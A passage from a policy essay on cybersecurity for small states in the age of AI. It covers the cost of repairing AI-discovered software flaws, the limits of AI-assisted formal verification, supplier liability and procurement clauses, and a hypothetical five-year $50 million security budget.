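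If the same share of the other 21,119 are real, about 19,000 flaws remain to be fixed. Assuming an engineer needs two days to check, fix and test each one, and costs $150,000 for a 220-day working year, clearing the backlog would take about 173 engineer-years and cost about $26 million. The real figure could be several times higher or lower, since some flaws are trivial, others require a redesign, and models keep finding more. But the cost would be small for the large companies that rely on this software, and users in every country would benefit.

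*Formal verification* goes further than repairing flaws one at a time, by proving mathematically that a program can't misbehave in a stated way for any input within set limits. A fuzzer may try a billion inputs and still miss the one that causes a crash, while a proof covers every input within those limits. Experts used to need years to write such a proof for a serious program. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a joint project with the company Theorem.

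The researchers converted existing fuzz tests into a *specification*, an exact statement of what the program must never do. Claude then wrote a proof that the compiled program obeys the specification, and a separate program checked each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that AI suits this work because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again, so it doesn't matter if the model makes things up.

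OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines, or 33 for each instruction. During this work, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory flaw in libexpat, a component that many programs use to read structured documents.

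The proofs also cover only 239 test entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, within a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V chips (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Most hospital computers use x86 chips, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a whole Linux program on x86, which the two companies believe is the first published. This suggests that the choice of chip is a temporary obstacle, though extending such proofs from one program to 123 libraries would take much more work.

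Deciding what to prove is a more lasting problem. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a proof verifies only its own model and specification, and that writing these is now the bottleneck. Their company works on verification, so it benefits from this view, but Datefold shows why they are right. The poisoned version of Datefold converted dates perfectly and sent passwords abroad without crashing. A proof that it never crashes would have been correct but protected no one. To catch the attack, somebody would have had to specify that a date converter must never use the network.

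Because of these limits, some code is better suited to formal verification than other code. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, the blogger astrangeattractor suggests verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with a definite plan for getting people to adopt the verified code, while also pursuing faster measures. Without an adoption plan, a clinic could keep running the old version for years.

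### Making suppliers responsible

Suppliers could also do more of the security work that weak institutions now do badly. Britain has banned shared default passwords on internet-connected consumer devices since 2024. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted the same year, will require makers of most connected products to sell them with secure default settings and to fix flaws for a set period. Such rules will make a clinic safer even if it never changes a setting. Customers will pay higher prices, but they will avoid some of the cost of fixing the same weakness in thousands of separate offices.

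A small country has trouble enforcing duties of its own. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagines a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a free American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a local court can probably hold the company responsible, but the American developer's duty is unsettled. Tran examines two remedies used in nuclear power and vaccination. *Strict liability* makes a company pay for harm even if it wasn't careless, and a pooled fund compensates victims without waiting for a court to assign fault. Tran doubts that rival powers will agree on binding rules for AI and doesn't propose a specific institution. Compensation would come only after a breach, but the prospect of paying gives suppliers a reason to prevent one.

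Careless rules could do harm. A volunteer who faced a lawsuit over free code might delete it, so the EU's act exempts software shared without a commercial purpose. Large suppliers might also stop selling in a small market that imposed unusual requirements.

Small states can avoid both problems through their contracts. A ministry can buy only products that meet the European rules, which manufacturers must already follow to sell in Europe. It can also require suppliers to keep an inventory of components, answer urgent warnings within two days and hand over passwords and source code when the contract ends. These clauses would have helped at eCitizen and at the imaginary agency in New South Wales. They cost little beyond a good lawyer's fees, so they are among the few measures here that a poor ministry can afford without giving up technicians. The ministry will have to wait for existing contracts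 to expire or pay to change them.

### Fifty million dollars

A hypothetical small state with 200 public bodies and 50,000 public employees has $50 million for AI security over five years. It could not afford a frontier model, because Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections that each one will cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027. It could pursue any of the other options on some scale, but not all of them at once.

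The state starts with the basics. Two physical login keys for every employee, at $25 each, cost $2.5 million. Monitoring software at $40 per employee per year costs $10 million. Sixty travelling technicians at $25,000 a year cost $7.5 million, and fifteen analysts at $40,000, enough to staff three desks day and night, cost $3 million. Another $7 million pays for backups and for replacing the worst of the old machines. That comes to $30 million. The state might divide its money like this:

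| Spending | Cost over five years | Partners needed | Effect in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching, logins, backups and monitoring | $30 million | None | Would have carried on as usual |
| AI tests and repairs of the state's own software | $5 million | A security firm with access to a strong model | Would have paused, or continued with an older model |
| A fifth of a regional server and testing team | $3 million | Four neighbours | Would have kept running with a weaker open-weight model |
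| Access guarantee and better contracts | $1 million | A producer state, a developer and suppliers | Might have kept the response team's accounts open |
| Repair of shared open-source software | $1 million | Maintainers and other donors | Finished fixes would have kept working, but new ones might have slowed |
| Reserve for emergencies | $10 million | None | Would have stayed unspent |

The state pays to repair its own software because nobody abroad will do it. It contributes little to repairing shared software because it expects others to do that work, since they have more to gain from it and more money to pay for it. If every state reasoned this way, shared software would not get repaired.

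It could instead spend $6.5 million on a server of its own. Suppose each public body has a 10% chance of a serious breach each year, which means about 20 breaches a year across the state, and that spending $30 million on basics halves that number. That spending would prevent 50 breaches over five years, at a cost of $600,000 per breach prevented. To match that cost per breach, the server would have to prevent about 11 of the 50 that remain.

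The server would not be worth its cost merely as insurance against another withdrawal like the one in June. At ten breaches a year, the state would expect about half a breach in 19 days, so even a server that prevented every breach would save very little. If the withdrawal lasted a full year, preventing all ten breaches would still not quite cover the cost. To be worth the money, the server would have to help with ordinary work every day, or attacks would have to become much more frequent while foreign models were unavailable.

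Some states should choose differently. A state on bad terms with both Washington and Beijing might lose access for years, and it may have files it can't show to a foreign company or a neighbour. It has a better case for its own server, which it could pay for from the reserve. A state whose public bodies already patch quickly and use strong logins would gain less from spending another $30 million on basic security, and could spend more of that money on testing and repairing its own software.
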